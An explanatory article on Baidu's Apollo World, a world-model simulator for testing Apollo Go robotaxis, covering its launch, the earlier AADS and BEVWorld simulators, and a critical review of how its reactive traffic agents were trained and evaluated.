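# Apollo World: Baidu's world model for autonomous driving

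## What was reported in October 2026 and what Baidu then released

Apollo World is a driving simulator that the Chinese technology company Baidu built for its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, so that the cars' software can drive in virtual city traffic before it drives on real roads. Baidu calls Apollo World a world model, meaning an AI system that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions within it. Here the environment is a street with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and the actions are those of a self-driving car.

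On 28 October 2026, shortly before Baidu presented the project, the Chinese financial paper STAR Market Daily reported that Baidu was developing a world model and would soon disclose its progress. TechNode's *Baidu reportedly developing world model as autonomous-driving ambitions expand* (2026), an English summary from the same day, reports that the paper suggested using the model for self-driving, where better predictions of nearby vehicles, pedestrians and road conditions could improve a car's decisions. The Chinese text, in 东方财富网's *百度将披露世界模型研发进展 或先用于自动驾驶* (2026), is one paragraph long. The reporters noted that Apollo Go had gathered road data in 28 cities, but also that Baidu served more than 50 companies in robotics, so the model might also be for robots. They could not establish what the model was for or how it related to Apollo Go, and Baidu did not comment.

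Baidu answered both questions six days later, on 3 November, when it presented Apollo World at its AI Day in Shenzhen. The company said it was already using the model to test and validate Apollo Go, according to Lucia's report from the event for TechNode, *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (2026). It mentioned robots only as a later extension. The project's speakers were Liang Wang, chief architect of Baidu's Intelligent Driving Group and chair of its technical committee, and Ze Yang, a distinguished architect in the same group who leads the world-model team. Later in November, Yang's team published a technical report, *Apollo World* (2026), with the equations, training data and test results that the launch had lacked, so almost everything known about the system comes from the people who built it.

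Accounts of the launch differ on what Baidu was using the model for. Lucia wrote of testing and validation, while Reuters reported in *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) that Baidu was already training its robotaxi fleet with it. Wang seems to have meant both. In the Securities Times account in 东方财富网's *百度首次披露Apollo World世界模型 提出“2+3”世界模型判定标尺* (2026), he described Apollo World as an examiner and also as a training ground where the "student", the driving software, can learn. Using the same simulator for both makes the test less reliable, because software that has practised in it may pass by having learned the simulator's quirks. In the technical report, Baidu's team names training as a purpose but presents only evaluations, which cover short dangerous encounters and complete trips from an origin to a destination, which it calls virtual rides.

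### How large Apollo Go is

Baidu built the model from Apollo Go's recordings, and the model is supposed to make Apollo Go's cars safer. At the launch, Baidu said the service had reached 28 cities, more than 23 million rides and more than 350 million kilometres of autonomous driving, according to Sia (2026), in *Baidu Unveils Apollo World*. More than 240 million of those kilometres were fully driverless. The cars presumably drove the remaining 110 million or so, nearly a third of the total, with a safety operator on board.

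The technical report gives higher figures than Baidu did in Shenzhen on 3 November, with 30 cities and more than 390 million kilometres as of October 2026. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a summary of Baidu's third-quarter results of 16 November, also gives 30 cities by October and more than 390 million kilometres by 31 October. It adds that Apollo Go drove about 34 million kilometres in the quarter. At that pace, the fleet would need about three and a half months to cover the 40 million kilometres between the two totals, so the Shenzhen figures, including those for rides and driverless kilometres, probably date from the summer.

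The figure of thirty cities counts places where Baidu has cars on the road, and in many of them the public cannot hail a driverless taxi. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, notes that the cities are at different stages, from road tests through passenger rides to fully driverless service. Apollo Go sells driverless rides in Dubai. In London it is testing on open roads with the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, and in Hong Kong it is running driverless tests on the airport island. Wuhan, long the showcase, lost commercial service after an outage in late March and was preparing a phased return in November.

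### The software under test

Apollo Go's driverless cars operate at Level 4 on the six-level scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within a defined area and under defined conditions, and no human has to stand ready to take over. The car's driving software, called the autonomy stack, turns data from cameras and lidar into steering, throttle and brake commands. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. In Shenzhen, Lucia asked about the choice to use both cameras and lidar, and Yang replied that the combination gives the system more information than vision alone. It also adds work for a simulator, which has to produce camera images and lidar measurements that agree with each other.

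For most of the past decade, engineers built autonomy stacks as a series of modules. One identified what was around the car, a second predicted how those objects would move, and a third planned the car's path. Wang blames this design for what he calls an impossible triangle, in which a company cannot achieve absolute safety, a humanlike ride and coverage of every kind of city at the same time. According to Gasgoo's account of the talks, *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), he argues that errors compound as they pass from module to module, and that the modules rely on hand-written rules.

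The alternative is an end-to-end driving model, in which one trained network turns sensor data into driving decisions. Tesla uses such a network, trained on video of human driving. This design has fewer handoffs between components where errors can build up, but it also gives engineers fewer intermediate outputs to inspect when something goes wrong. Wang conceded that end-to-end models are less predictable. He told the audience that virtual testing helps catch their problems before Baidu deploys them at scale.

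End-to-end driving is still new for Apollo Go. According to the Securities Times account of the launch, the service had driven more than a million kilometres fully driverless with end-to-end technology. If the true figure is close to a million, that is less than half of one percent of the 240 million driverless kilometres. The rest were presumably driven with software of the older design, so the total is weak evidence about the end-to-end software.

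Baidu could collect the missing experience on real roads, but only slowly, because each new version already needs more than 700,000 kilometres of road testing on average, according to Yang. The events that matter most also happen unpredictably. Wang's examples included a child who darts across the road and an arguing couple who lie down in the car's blind spot. Nobody can stage such events with a two-tonne vehicle to test whether an update works.

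### Why a recording is not enough

Engineers have long filled part of the gap with replay simulation. They record a real drive and play it back with new software controlling the car under test, called the ego vehicle. The other road users repeat their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. This works well as long as the new software drives almost exactly like the old, and it has the advantage that everything in the scene really happened.

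Replaying a recorded drive becomes unreliable when a software update changes how the ego vehicle drives, even if the change is an improvement. Gasgoo's example is an update that makes the ego vehicle change lanes one second earlier than in the recording. Suppose that in the recording it moved left at the tenth second, and a van in the left lane then slowed to let it in. With the update, it moves at the ninth second. A real van driver would also slow sooner, but the recorded van slows only when it did originally, and by then it may have driven through the ego vehicle's rear corner. If so, the simulator logs a collision from which engineers can learn nothing about the update.

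Replay can also make the software look safer than it is. If the update cuts in with less room than before, the van still slows because it did in the recording, and a manoeuvre that depended on another driver's patience is counted as safe. From the ninth second on, the recording also has no images from the ego vehicle's position, because the cameras were never there. They were in the right-hand lane until the tenth second.

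The test needs a closed-loop simulation, in which the ego vehicle's actions change what happens next and what its sensors then receive. The van has to react to the early lane change, and the simulator has to produce the view from the left lane. Baidu's team makes the same point in its introduction with an unprotected left turn. The oncoming car may continue or slow down, a pedestrian may step out, and the robotaxi may wait or go, but a recording preserves only one outcome.

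The team also measured how much the behaviour of surrounding traffic matters. It put the autonomy stack from Apollo Go's robotaxis in control of the ego vehicle and compared replayed traffic with traffic that a model steered in response. About 7.7% of a set of ordinary recorded scenes ended in a collision under replay, compared with about 1.1% when the traffic was reactive. Baidu interprets most of the replay crashes as artefacts, because real drivers would not have kept driving into the robotaxi. That is plausible and fits the example of the van, but simulated drivers who give way too readily would produce the same drop, and the two percentages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

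### The "2+3" criteria

In Shenzhen, Baidu also proposed a standard for what counts as a world model. A standard would help because, as Gasgoo notes, companies now use the term for video generators, 3D scenes that users can explore, and models that predict the effects of actions. Baidu's standard sets two requirements that a system must meet to count as a world model, and three measures of how good it is. Sia gives the definitions in English.

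The first requirement is causality, which means the system has to predict the next moment from only the past and the present. Many video generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into data in a series of steps. The network learns to remove noise that engineers have added to real images, and can then produce a picture from pure noise. A diffusion model for video can process all the frames of a clip together, so that the last frame influences the first. This does no harm in a film clip, but a driving simulator cannot work that way, because the next frame depends on a steering command that the autonomy stack has not yet given. Baidu's own generator is also a diffusion model, and the team had to retrain it to use only the present and the past.

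The second requirement is interactivity, which means that an outside action changes what happens next. Replay simulation does not meet this requirement, and neither does any video generator that takes a prompt and then generates its whole clip without further input.

Then come the measures of quality:

- **Physical accuracy** covers whether the simulated world follows the laws of the real one, and whether skills that a system learns in simulation still work outside it.
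- **Persistence** is the ability to run for a long time without objects or details drifting. A parked lorry should still be the same lorry a minute later.
- **Real-time speed** means low delay, with a computing time that stays stable as the scene grows more crowded.

The definition is reasonable. Its two requirements describe what any closed-loop driving test needs, and an outsider could check them from a system's design. Its obvious weakness as a standard is that Baidu wrote the test its own product is meant to pass, and announced both on the same afternoon. Baidu also gave the quality measures without pass marks and did not name an outside body to apply them.

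Baidu treats physical accuracy as a matter of degree rather than as one of its two requirements for a world model, although any claim about safety depends on it. A simulator in which cars brake too well on wet asphalt would therefore still qualify. Wang told the audience that a world model should be "an examiner of autonomous-driving safety" rather than a painter of videos, but neither requirement ensures that its safety results are correct.

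The technical report's list is somewhat different. The team asks for "driveable worlds", in which traffic responds plausibly to the ego vehicle, observations arrive in causal order and the scene stays consistent over time. These requirements match those given at the launch. The team adds that cameras and lidar must describe compatible scenes, a requirement specific to cars that carry both, and leaves out real-time speed. Baidu stressed speed in Shenzhen, claiming that Apollo World can simulate up to 100,000 kilometres a day. Speed determines how much testing a company can afford, but it has less bearing on whether the results are right.

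### One turn of the loop

Apollo World meets the first two criteria by connecting two models and the autonomy stack in a loop. The first model predicts where the traffic agents (simulated cars, cyclists and pedestrians) will be a moment later, based on their recent movements, their destinations, the map and the ego vehicle's current action. The simulator uses those positions to draw a layout for each camera and lidar on the car, showing lanes, road edges and boxes for road users. The second model, a diffusion model, turns the layouts into the images and laser measurements that the real sensors would produce. Where Baidu has rebuilt a real street in 3D from its recordings, views of that reconstruction can replace the layouts. The same autonomy stack that Baidu runs on its robotaxis receives the sensor data and route directions, and outputs steering, throttle and brake commands. A model of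 the car's mechanics calculates where those commands take the ego vehicle, and the traffic model starts again from the new position. When the ego vehicle changes lane a second early, the van behind it can now brake a second early too, and the next images show the street from the left-hand lane.

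## Baidu's earlier driving simulators

Baidu researchers had been working on parts of this loop since at least 2018. Two of their published systems come closest to Apollo World. AADS (augmented autonomous driving simulation) appeared in 2019 and put simulated traffic into photographs of real streets. BEVWorld, from 2024, used neural networks to predict what a car's cameras and lidar would record over the next three seconds. Neither team reported a test in which an autonomy stack drove.

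### AADS: simulated traffic in real streets

By 2018, there were alternatives to replay. Some simulators controlled the surrounding vehicles with preset rules, but such rules cannot easily cover the variety of traffic on open roads, according to 机器之心's *AI开始教AI开车！无人驾驶的下一场竞赛，在虚拟世界打响* (2026). Several simulators, including the open-source CARLA, also borrowed their graphics from video games. Designers built streets by hand as 3D models, and a game engine drew them from the simulated car's position.

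A game engine can draw any view, including those missing from a recording, but the scenery is expensive and looks artificial. *Augmented LiDAR Simulator for Autonomous Driving*, a Baidu paper by Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), put the price of photorealistic scenes at more than $10,000 per kilometre. Baidu was also trying game graphics. Unity (2018), which makes a widely used game engine, announced that December that it would develop a real-time simulation product with Baidu.

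Two weeks before that announcement, a team from Baidu Research and several universities had submitted a paper proposing driving simulation without hand-built streets. *Science Robotics* published the paper, *AADS* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2019), on 27 March 2019. Ruigang Yang conceived the project, and the three lead authors did the work as interns at Baidu Research. The *People* page of ApolloScape, Baidu's open driving dataset, lists Yang as the company's chief scientist for 3D vision.

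The team mounted laser scanners and a pair of cameras on an SUV, drove it through the streets at about 30 km/h and took pictures roughly once every metre. Labels in the data marked every car, cyclist and pedestrian, so software could remove them from the pictures and the laser scan and fill the holes, leaving empty streets.

To draw the empty street from a new position, AADS took the four nearest photographs and used the distances from the laser scan to move their pixels to where they would appear from the new viewpoint. Blending the four results left visible errors, so the program chose one photograph to copy from for each pixel. It favoured photographs taken from a similar position and angle, and placed the seams where colour and depth matched. Replay cannot provide this view when a software update makes the ego vehicle change lanes a second early. The team produced a video of the front-camera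 view from a car that changed lanes several times.

AADS then added traffic, drawing on a method that Ren, Xiang and colleagues had described in *Heter-Sim* (2018). It placed cars, cyclists and pedestrians at random positions and gave each one a starting velocity. At every step, it gave each a new velocity from a library recorded in real traffic, choosing the one with the lowest score on a function that penalised, among other things, abrupt changes of speed, likely collisions and the wrong direction. A simulated car could therefore slow down for another one, unlike a replayed car. Finally, AADS estimated the light in the photographs and drew 3D models of the road users into them, with matching shadows.

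The lidar data came from the simulator that Fang and colleagues had built. For each of the sensor's 64 laser beams, it calculated which surface the beam would hit and how much energy would come back:

returned energy = emitted energy × surface reflectivity × angle factor × e^(−0.004 × distance)

The simulator recorded no point if too little energy returned. Fang and colleagues also measured real sensors on parked cars, because the beams were usually one to three degrees off their specified angles.

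### What the AADS tests showed

Most of the tests measured whether data from AADS could help train other software. The evidence for the camera images is weak. Li and colleagues trained one object detector on 1,600 real images and another on the same images plus 800 from AADS, then tested both on street scenes from a separate dataset. The added images improved the results by roughly 1%. The team suggested that its images were closer to reality than game graphics, but the second detector also had 50% more images to learn from, which could explain the gain. The team did not report a run with 800 game images added instead, which it would have needed to support the comparison.

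The lidar results are stronger. A network trained to pick out road users on 100,000 simulated lidar frames did better than one trained on 4,000 hand-labelled real frames, and came close to networks trained on 16,000 and 100,000 real frames. Training on simulated data and then on 1,600 real frames beat training on 16,000 real frames alone. With 32,000 real frames, the same method beat training on 100,000 real frames alone. Li and colleagues concluded that simulation could save 80 to 90% of the labelling. Using 1,600 real frames instead of 16,000 does save 90%, but using 32,000 instead of 100,000 saves only 68%.

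Results were worse on data from elsewhere. Fang and colleagues tested detectors on KITTI, a public dataset recorded in Germany, and counted a detection only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 70%. A detector trained on their simulated lidar reached an average precision of 30%, compared with 15% for one trained on lidar from CARLA and 65% for one trained on real KITTI data. Training on the simulated data first and then on the real data gave 72%, which was better than using real data alone.

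The traffic tests are more relevant to Apollo World. On a straight four-lane road, AADS reproduced the speeds of road users and the gaps between them more accurately than an earlier method did. Li and colleagues also found that placing objects in the simulated lidar scenes based on real traffic gave accuracy 4 to 7% higher than placing them at random or by fixed rules. Because this comparison concerned only placement, it is better evidence for the value of realistic traffic than the tests in which the simulated data also enlarged the training set.

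AADS could simulate only streets that someone had scanned, in the light and weather on the day of the scan. The pictures got worse as the viewpoint moved away from the scanning car's route. Li and colleagues considered this acceptable because cars mostly stay on flat roads and don't need a view from above.

AADS largely solved the problem of the missing view, at least for ordinary lane changes. Its simulated road users also avoided collisions and yielded to pedestrians, so they might have reacted to a robotaxi if engineers had added one as another moving object. Li and colleagues wrote that the system could simulate everything from perception to planning in a closed loop, but their experiments covered only perception and the prediction of other road users' paths. They did not test how the traffic would respond to a car under software control, or whether a simulated drive would stay consistent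 over a whole trip.

### BEVWorld: predicting cameras and lidar together

*BEVWorld* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) replaced the photographs, 3D models and traffic rules with networks trained on recorded drives. The paper first appeared in July 2024 and was later revised. All ten authors list Baidu as their affiliation.

BEVWorld's main idea is to store a scene from all sensors in a single grid seen from above, the bird's-eye view (BEV) in its name. In camera images, near objects hide distant ones, and an object's apparent size is a poor guide to its distance. *HERMES++* (2026), a later paper on driving world models, explains that a grid seen from above preserves the scene's geometry.

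A first network, the encoder, combines six camera images and a lidar scan from one moment of driving and compresses them into a grid of 96 by 96 cells. Each cell holds four numbers, for a total of just under 37,000. The grid covers an area 160 metres on each side, so a cell is about 1.7 metres wide.

A decoder turns the grid back into sensor data. It first expands the flat grid into a 3D block, because the grid stores no explicit heights. For each point of a camera image, it then follows a line from the camera into the block and samples 150 positions along it. Each position *i* has an opacity αᵢ between 0 and 1, and its weight in the image is

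wᵢ = αᵢ × (1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

A position therefore has a large weight wᵢ if it is solid and nothing solid lies in front of it. For lidar, the decoder follows the laser beam in the same way and adds up wᵢtᵢ, where tᵢ is the distance to position *i*, to get the distance the lidar would measure. Since the images and distances come from the same block, a van in the picture should also appear in the right place in the lidar data. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) presents this as BEVWorld's solution to geometric disagreement between sensors.

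Prediction happens entirely in the grids. A diffusion model takes the grids for the present and two earlier moments, along with the ego vehicle's past and planned movements, and produces six future grids, half a second apart. The decoder then turns these into images and lidar data. The model produces all six grids at once because predicting them one after another would let small errors build up.

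This choice makes BEVWorld awkward to use in a closed loop, because the user has to supply the ego vehicle's movements for all three seconds in advance. Engineers could keep only the first predicted frame and rerun the model after each new command, but errors could then build up, which the design was meant to prevent.

### How good the forecasts were

Zhang and colleagues used two datasets. The first, nuScenes, is a public collection of real drives recorded with six cameras and lidar. It has 700 training videos of 20 seconds each, or less than four hours of driving. The second consisted of three million frames that the team collected in the CARLA simulator, across eight virtual towns and 14 kinds of weather.

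Researchers often judge generated images by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares their statistics with those of real images; lower scores are better. On nuScenes, BEVWorld scored 19.0 and the rival model Drive-WM scored 20.3. BEVWorld had a larger lead on the equivalent measure for video, scoring 154 against Drive-WM's 212.5. Drive-WM did better than BEVWorld, with 15.8 for images and 122.7 for video, when it also used human annotations of the scene, such as the positions of road users. Zhang and colleagues did not use them because annotation limits how much data a model can learn from.

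The team measured lidar accuracy by Chamfer distance, which is small when every predicted point has a real point nearby and vice versa. For forecasts three seconds ahead, BEVWorld scored 0.73. Copilot4D, which predicts only lidar, scored 0.58 with a technique that doubles the computation and 1.40 without it. Zhang and colleagues did not use the technique and regard 1.40 as the fair comparison. Copilot4D's best forecasts were still more accurate, although BEVWorld also produced camera images and used three past frames instead of six.

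Quality declined quickly as the model predicted further ahead. In the team's test at fixed intervals on nuScenes, FID rose from 22.9 at one second to 37.4 at three seconds. FID was 5.5 when the decoder only had to reproduce existing frames, so most of the loss came from forecasting rather than compression.

The encoder also served as a starting point for networks that detect objects. Zhang and colleagues highlight a gain of 13.4 percentage points in average precision for a detector that uses two successive frames. However, that detector had an unusually weak baseline, reaching only 25.3% without the pretrained encoder, compared with 33.8% for a single-frame detector. The single-frame detector gained 7.4 points, which is still substantial.

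The paper reports two weaknesses. The diffusion model needs about 50 steps to turn noise into a forecast, so it is slow and uses a lot of computing power, and moving objects sometimes come out blurred. Blur is a serious flaw in a driving simulator because the car has to avoid those objects.

BEVWorld went further than AADS in generating camera and lidar data from a single representation of the scene, without using 3D models. But it gave engineers less control over traffic, because other road users were patterns in the predicted grids and had no goals that an engineer could set. They might have changed course when the ego vehicle did, since the forecast depended on its movements. The authors showed examples in which commands to turn or change speed altered the generated view, but they did not measure whether nearby drivers reacted sensibly. Their forecasts ended after three seconds, and they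 did not connect the model to a working autonomy stack.

### Whether Apollo World grew out of these projects

Baidu has not documented that Apollo World was developed directly from AADS or BEVWorld. *Apollo World* cites neither paper among its 153 references, and none of its contributors' names matches an author of either. 机器之心 discussed the shortcomings of older simulators in its account of the launch but mentioned neither project.

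Unlike BEVWorld, Apollo World has traffic agents with their own goals, and its sensor generator keeps separate representations for cameras and lidar instead of compressing both into one grid. Like AADS, it uses real streets, but the technical report credits the reconstruction methods to other, more recent work.

Liang Wang, one of Apollo World's two project leads, shares a name with a co-author of the 2018 lidar simulator that supplied part of AADS. The Org's *Liang Wang*, a business directory profile, describes a chief architect who joined Baidu in 2013 and holds a doctorate from the University of Kentucky. Ruigang Yang had been a professor there, so the two Wangs are probably the same person, though no source confirms it. Yang later left for Inceptio, according to The Org's *Ruigang Yang*.

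The other project lead, Ze Yang, shares a name with the first author of UniSim, a closed-loop sensor simulator from 2023. BEVWorld cites UniSim for the method it uses to turn its grid into images, and Baidu's team compares its street reconstructions with UniSim's. If this is the same Ze Yang, BEVWorld and Apollo World are both connected to his earlier work, but that would not make one the successor of the other.

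## Simulated road users that react to the robotaxi

AADS moved its simulated traffic by choosing velocities from a library, and BEVWorld represented other road users only as patterns in a predicted grid. Apollo World gives every simulated car, cyclist and pedestrian its own destination. A trained network called Agent Dynamics determines how these traffic agents move, based on what the robotaxi and the agents around them are doing. Another network, Agent Generation, adds new agents as the robotaxi drives into streets that would otherwise be empty. Both networks are central to safety testing because a simulated near miss is informative only if the other driver behaves roughly as a real one would.

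### How Agent Dynamics moves the traffic

Agent Dynamics advances the traffic in short steps. At each step, according to Baidu's technical report *Apollo World*, it receives every agent's size, category and recent history of position, speed, heading and acceleration. It also receives a goal for each agent, which specifies a target position and heading but no arrival time or speed. A driver whose goal lies across a junction can therefore go first, wait or change lanes on the way. The map supplies lanes, stop lines, crosswalks, speed limits and the state of the traffic lights. A grid centred on the robotaxi marks obstacles and areas where nobody can drive, such as barriers and construction zones.

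The network is a transformer, the type of model that also underlies chatbots. Each agent starts as a list of numbers summarising its own history. The network then mixes in information about nearby agents and lanes, with weights that depend partly on their relative position and heading. It makes a rough forecast of each agent's path early on and uses it as a guide in the later layers. Obstacles come in at the end. A grid cell at a distance of *d* cells from the agent gets the weight

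w = e^(−d²/2)

so an obstacle one cell away has a weight of 0.61, and one three cells away has a weight of only 0.01.

The network's task is to estimate a probability:

P(next states of all agents | past states, goals, map and obstacles, the ego vehicle's current action)

Replay simulation has nothing that corresponds to the last term, the ego vehicle's current action.

For each agent, Agent Dynamics chooses from a vocabulary of 2,048 short motion segments, much as a language model chooses the next word. It does not output coordinates. Each segment combines a small displacement with a change of heading. Cars, cyclists and pedestrians each have their own vocabulary. Baidu's team cut the segments from recorded drives and grouped them by type of movement. Within each group, the team repeatedly picked one segment and discarded the others that nearly matched it. Treating the groups separately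 kept rarer movements in the vocabulary.

By default, the network picks the segment with the highest probability. The simulator moves every agent along its segment for one update interval, calculates the new positions and speeds, adds them to the histories and runs the network again. Each new prediction uses the robotaxi's latest action and position, so the most likely segment for each agent around it can change. 机器之心 described an example from the launch in which a neighbouring car could merge when the robotaxi drove up onto an elevated road, but might stop and wait when the robotaxi stayed on the surface road.

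Before applying each move, the simulator checks it for faults such as collisions, crossed barriers, departures from the drivable area and stalled agents. If a move fails, a conventional planner takes over and calculates a path and speed for the next few moments. It tries to stay close to the network's prediction while keeping safe distances, staying on the road and making smooth progress. Its plan must pass the same checks. Meanwhile, the network keeps making predictions and regains control once one passes.

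These checks keep one bad prediction from ruining a long simulation, but they may also remove behaviour that a robotaxi has to handle. Real drivers sometimes hit other cars, and a robotaxi won't encounter such drivers in a simulator that rejects every move ending in a collision. The technical report does not give the share of moves that the planner replaces, or explain what happens when the planner's solution also fails. Baidu's team ran its published tests of Agent Dynamics with the planner switched off, so collisions are probably rarer in the complete simulator than in the published results.

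### What the network learned from

Lucia reported from the launch that Baidu had trained Apollo World on more than 1 billion "high-value frames". That matches the training data for the two traffic networks, which totals about 1.2 billion frames. About 712 million show ordinary driving, and the team selected the other 504 million or so because road users were interacting. "High-value" is too strong a term for the ordinary frames, which make up more than half of the total. The network that generates camera and lidar data learned from a much smaller set.

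If the frames are a tenth of a second apart, as they are in Baidu's sensor recordings, they add up to about 34,000 hours. At an average of 30 km/h, that would be roughly a million kilometres, compared with the more than 390 million that Apollo Go's cars have driven. Each frame can show dozens of road users, so the data still covers a great deal of traffic.

The team smoothed the recorded paths before training to remove tracking errors, and set limits on acceleration and on how quickly a path could begin to curve. Depending on the limits, which the team does not give, this could make some real emergency braking and swerving look gentler than it was.

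### Three stages of training

Training began with imitation. Baidu's team translated each recorded path into the closest sequence of motion segments, and trained the network to give those segments a high probability. The main quantity that training reduces is

L = −Σᵢ log P(aᵢ = aᵢ*)

where aᵢ is the segment that the network predicts for agent *i* and aᵢ* is the one that matches the recording. L is zero if the network gives every recorded segment a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall. The team added a term for the distance between the predicted and recorded paths, and others that make the network reconstruct hidden parts of the map and the obstacle grid.

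In this stage the network always continues from a real history, but in a simulation it has to continue from its own earlier predictions. If it places a cyclist 20 centimetres too far to the left, the next prediction starts from a position the real cyclist never held, and the error can grow with every step.

The team therefore continued with closed-loop supervised fine-tuning, in which the network's predictions become its next inputs for several steps, and training compares the resulting path with the recorded one. A slight change in the probabilities usually leaves the most likely segment the same and occasionally switches it to a different one, so the error doesn't change gradually and training has no useful gradient for reducing it. The team used a standard workaround called a straight-through estimator, in which the agent moves along the chosen segment, but training calculates corrections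 as if it had moved along a weighted average of the 32 most likely segments.

Neither imitation nor closed-loop fine-tuning treats a crash as worse than any other error of the same size. A simulated car half a metre off its recorded path receives much the same correction whether it has drifted into an empty lane or into a parked van. The last stage, reinforcement learning, addresses this by letting the network steer the traffic and making choices that lead to penalties less likely. The penalties have these weights:

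| What the agent does | Weight |
|---|---|
| Overlaps with another agent | −10 |
| Crosses a hard boundary | −10 |
| Comes closer to another agent than a safety margin | −2 |
| Drifts sideways from its recorded path | −1 |
| Strays from its recorded trajectory overall | −0.2 |
| Drives clearly slower than in the recording | −0.15 |

Without constraints, a network trained this way might avoid collisions by driving in ways no human would. To reduce this risk, Baidu's team limited how much the network could change from its previous version, continued some of the imitation training at the same time, and adjusted only the later parts of the network, not the earlier parts that interpret the scene.

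The weights still mostly favour giving way. A simulated driver who brakes for the robotaxi and loses a few seconds incurs a small penalty, while one who holds course and hits it incurs a large one. The terms measure different things, though, so their weights aren't directly comparable. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) also fine-tuned a traffic model with reinforcement learning, but rewarded it for scoring well on a standard measure of realism.

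### What each stage achieved

Baidu's team tested the network after each stage on a set of ordinary recorded driving with about 1.25 million frames:

| Measure | Imitation | Closed-loop fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position error | 0.79 m | 0.74 m | 0.78 m |
| Final position error | 1.58 m | 1.47 m | 1.53 m |
| Agents reaching their goals | 77.3% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
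| All collisions involving traffic agents | 1.60% | 1.51% | 0.60% |
| Collisions with the ego vehicle | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.07% |
| Entering areas closed to traffic | 0.32% | 0.30% | 0.26% |

The average position error is the mean distance between an agent's predicted and recorded positions over four seconds, and the final error is the distance at the end of that time. "Ego-collision rate" is the team's term for the share of collisions with the ego vehicle. The last row covers agents that cross a barrier or enter another area where they cannot drive. The team does not say whether the percentages are shares of agents or of whole scenes.

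Closed-loop fine-tuning improved every measure, though it barely reduced the number of collisions. Reinforcement learning cut the collision rate by 60% but undid most of the gain in position accuracy. This is a good tradeoff for a simulator, because two cars occupying the same space is nearly always wrong, while a larger position error can come from normal behavior, such as an agent waiting two seconds longer than its real counterpart did.

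The remaining 0.60% may not be far above the rate in real recordings, where errors in positions and box sizes can make cars appear to overlap when they never touched. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured a collision rate of 0.40% in *nuPlan-R*, a test for driving software, among surrounding vehicles that repeated their recorded paths. The comparison is rough because their data and method differ from Baidu's. Baidu did not publish the same figure for its own recordings.

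Reinforcement learning reduced the agents' collisions with the ego vehicle, the car under test, by more than three quarters, a larger drop than for collisions overall. This could reflect more realistic driving, since very few people hit a robotaxi, but it could also mean the agents had become too accommodating.

### The realism score

Baidu's team reports that Agent Dynamics scored 0.7502 for realism on the measure used in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition that the American robotaxi company Waymo runs for traffic models. The score measures how closely the statistical patterns of simulated traffic match those of recorded traffic. A model simulates each scene many times, usually 32, and the test calculates how likely the recorded values would be given the spread of the simulated ones. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) describes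 the result as a weighted average between 0 and 1.

The average combines measures of motion, such as speed and acceleration, with measures of interaction, such as distance to the nearest object and time to collision. It also includes measures of agents' position relative to the road, such as distance from its edge. According to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), the 2025 version added a measure of whether vehicles run red lights, with a weight of 5%.

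Published scores fall in a narrow band, and a score of 0.75 does not mean that 75% of the traffic is realistic. Even SUMO, an open-source simulator that moves cars by fixed rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the test. For Waymo's 2025 test, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists 0.7855 for SMART-R1, a leading model, and 0.7200 for another model, VBD. Baidu's score would fall between them, but it can't be ranked against them because the team calculated it on its own recordings and did not specify which version of the test it used.

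Realism in this sense also differs from avoiding collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the traffic model with the highest realism score, 0.755, had a worse collision rate than models with lower scores. Baidu published only one score, so we can't compare realism before and after reinforcement learning. If the score stayed the same while collisions fell by 60%, the agents probably became more competent without becoming less human. If it dropped, that would suggest they had started yielding more than human drivers do.

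That score may also describe a different mode from the one in the collision tests. By default, the network always takes the most likely segment, so it cannot produce the varied simulations of each scene that the competition's method needs. Baidu's team probably turned on random sampling for the realism test.

### Replayed and reactive traffic compared

The reactive traffic in Baidu's comparison with replay was Agent Dynamics. Under replay, Apollo Go's autonomy stack passed 92.32% of ordinary scenes, so 7.68% ended in a collision. Agent Dynamics "repaired" 86.54% of these, meaning that the collision no longer happened when the traffic could react. The share left over is

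7.68% × (1 − 0.8654) ≈ 1.03%

With reactive traffic, however, the stack passed 98.94% of all scenes, so 1.06% ended in a collision. The difference of about 0.03 percentage points is too large to be a rounding error. In two or three scenes out of 10,000, the reactive traffic must have caused a collision that did not happen under replay. A few new collisions are to be expected when traffic can behave differently. For example, a driver who slows for the robotaxi in one scene may enter its path at a worse moment in another.

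Baidu's team also tested the stack on a safety-critical set of about 490,000 frames with recorded traffic conflicts. The stack passed 0% of these scenes under replay and 93.68% with reactive traffic. The 0% almost certainly reflects how the team chose the scenes. Apollo Go's cars cannot have crashed in all of these recordings, and a working autonomy stack would not fail every difficult scene by chance. The team probably kept only the scenes in which the current software collided with replayed traffic. If so, the selection guaranteed the 0%, and only the 93.68% is a test result.

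Choosing scenes in this way also makes improvement easy. Many collisions depend on two vehicles reaching the same spot within a fraction of a second of each other. If a test set contains only such cases, almost any change in the traffic will prevent some of them, even one unrelated to sensible driving. Baidu could have measured this effect by randomly shifting the replayed cars' timing and counting how many collisions disappeared, but the technical report contains no such comparison.

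It is also odd that reactive traffic eliminated a larger share of the collisions in the dangerous set than in the ordinary one. Perhaps more of the collisions in the ordinary set were ones that other drivers could not prevent, such as those with parked vehicles. Baidu does not report what hit what, so the reason is unknown.

### Whether agents that give way hide mistakes

The main objection to the comparison is that simulated drivers who give way may prevent collisions that the robotaxi's errors would otherwise cause. If the robotaxi pulls out of a side street too late and an approaching van brakes hard to avoid it, the simulator records no collision. On a real street, the van's driver might have been looking at a phone and not braked in time.

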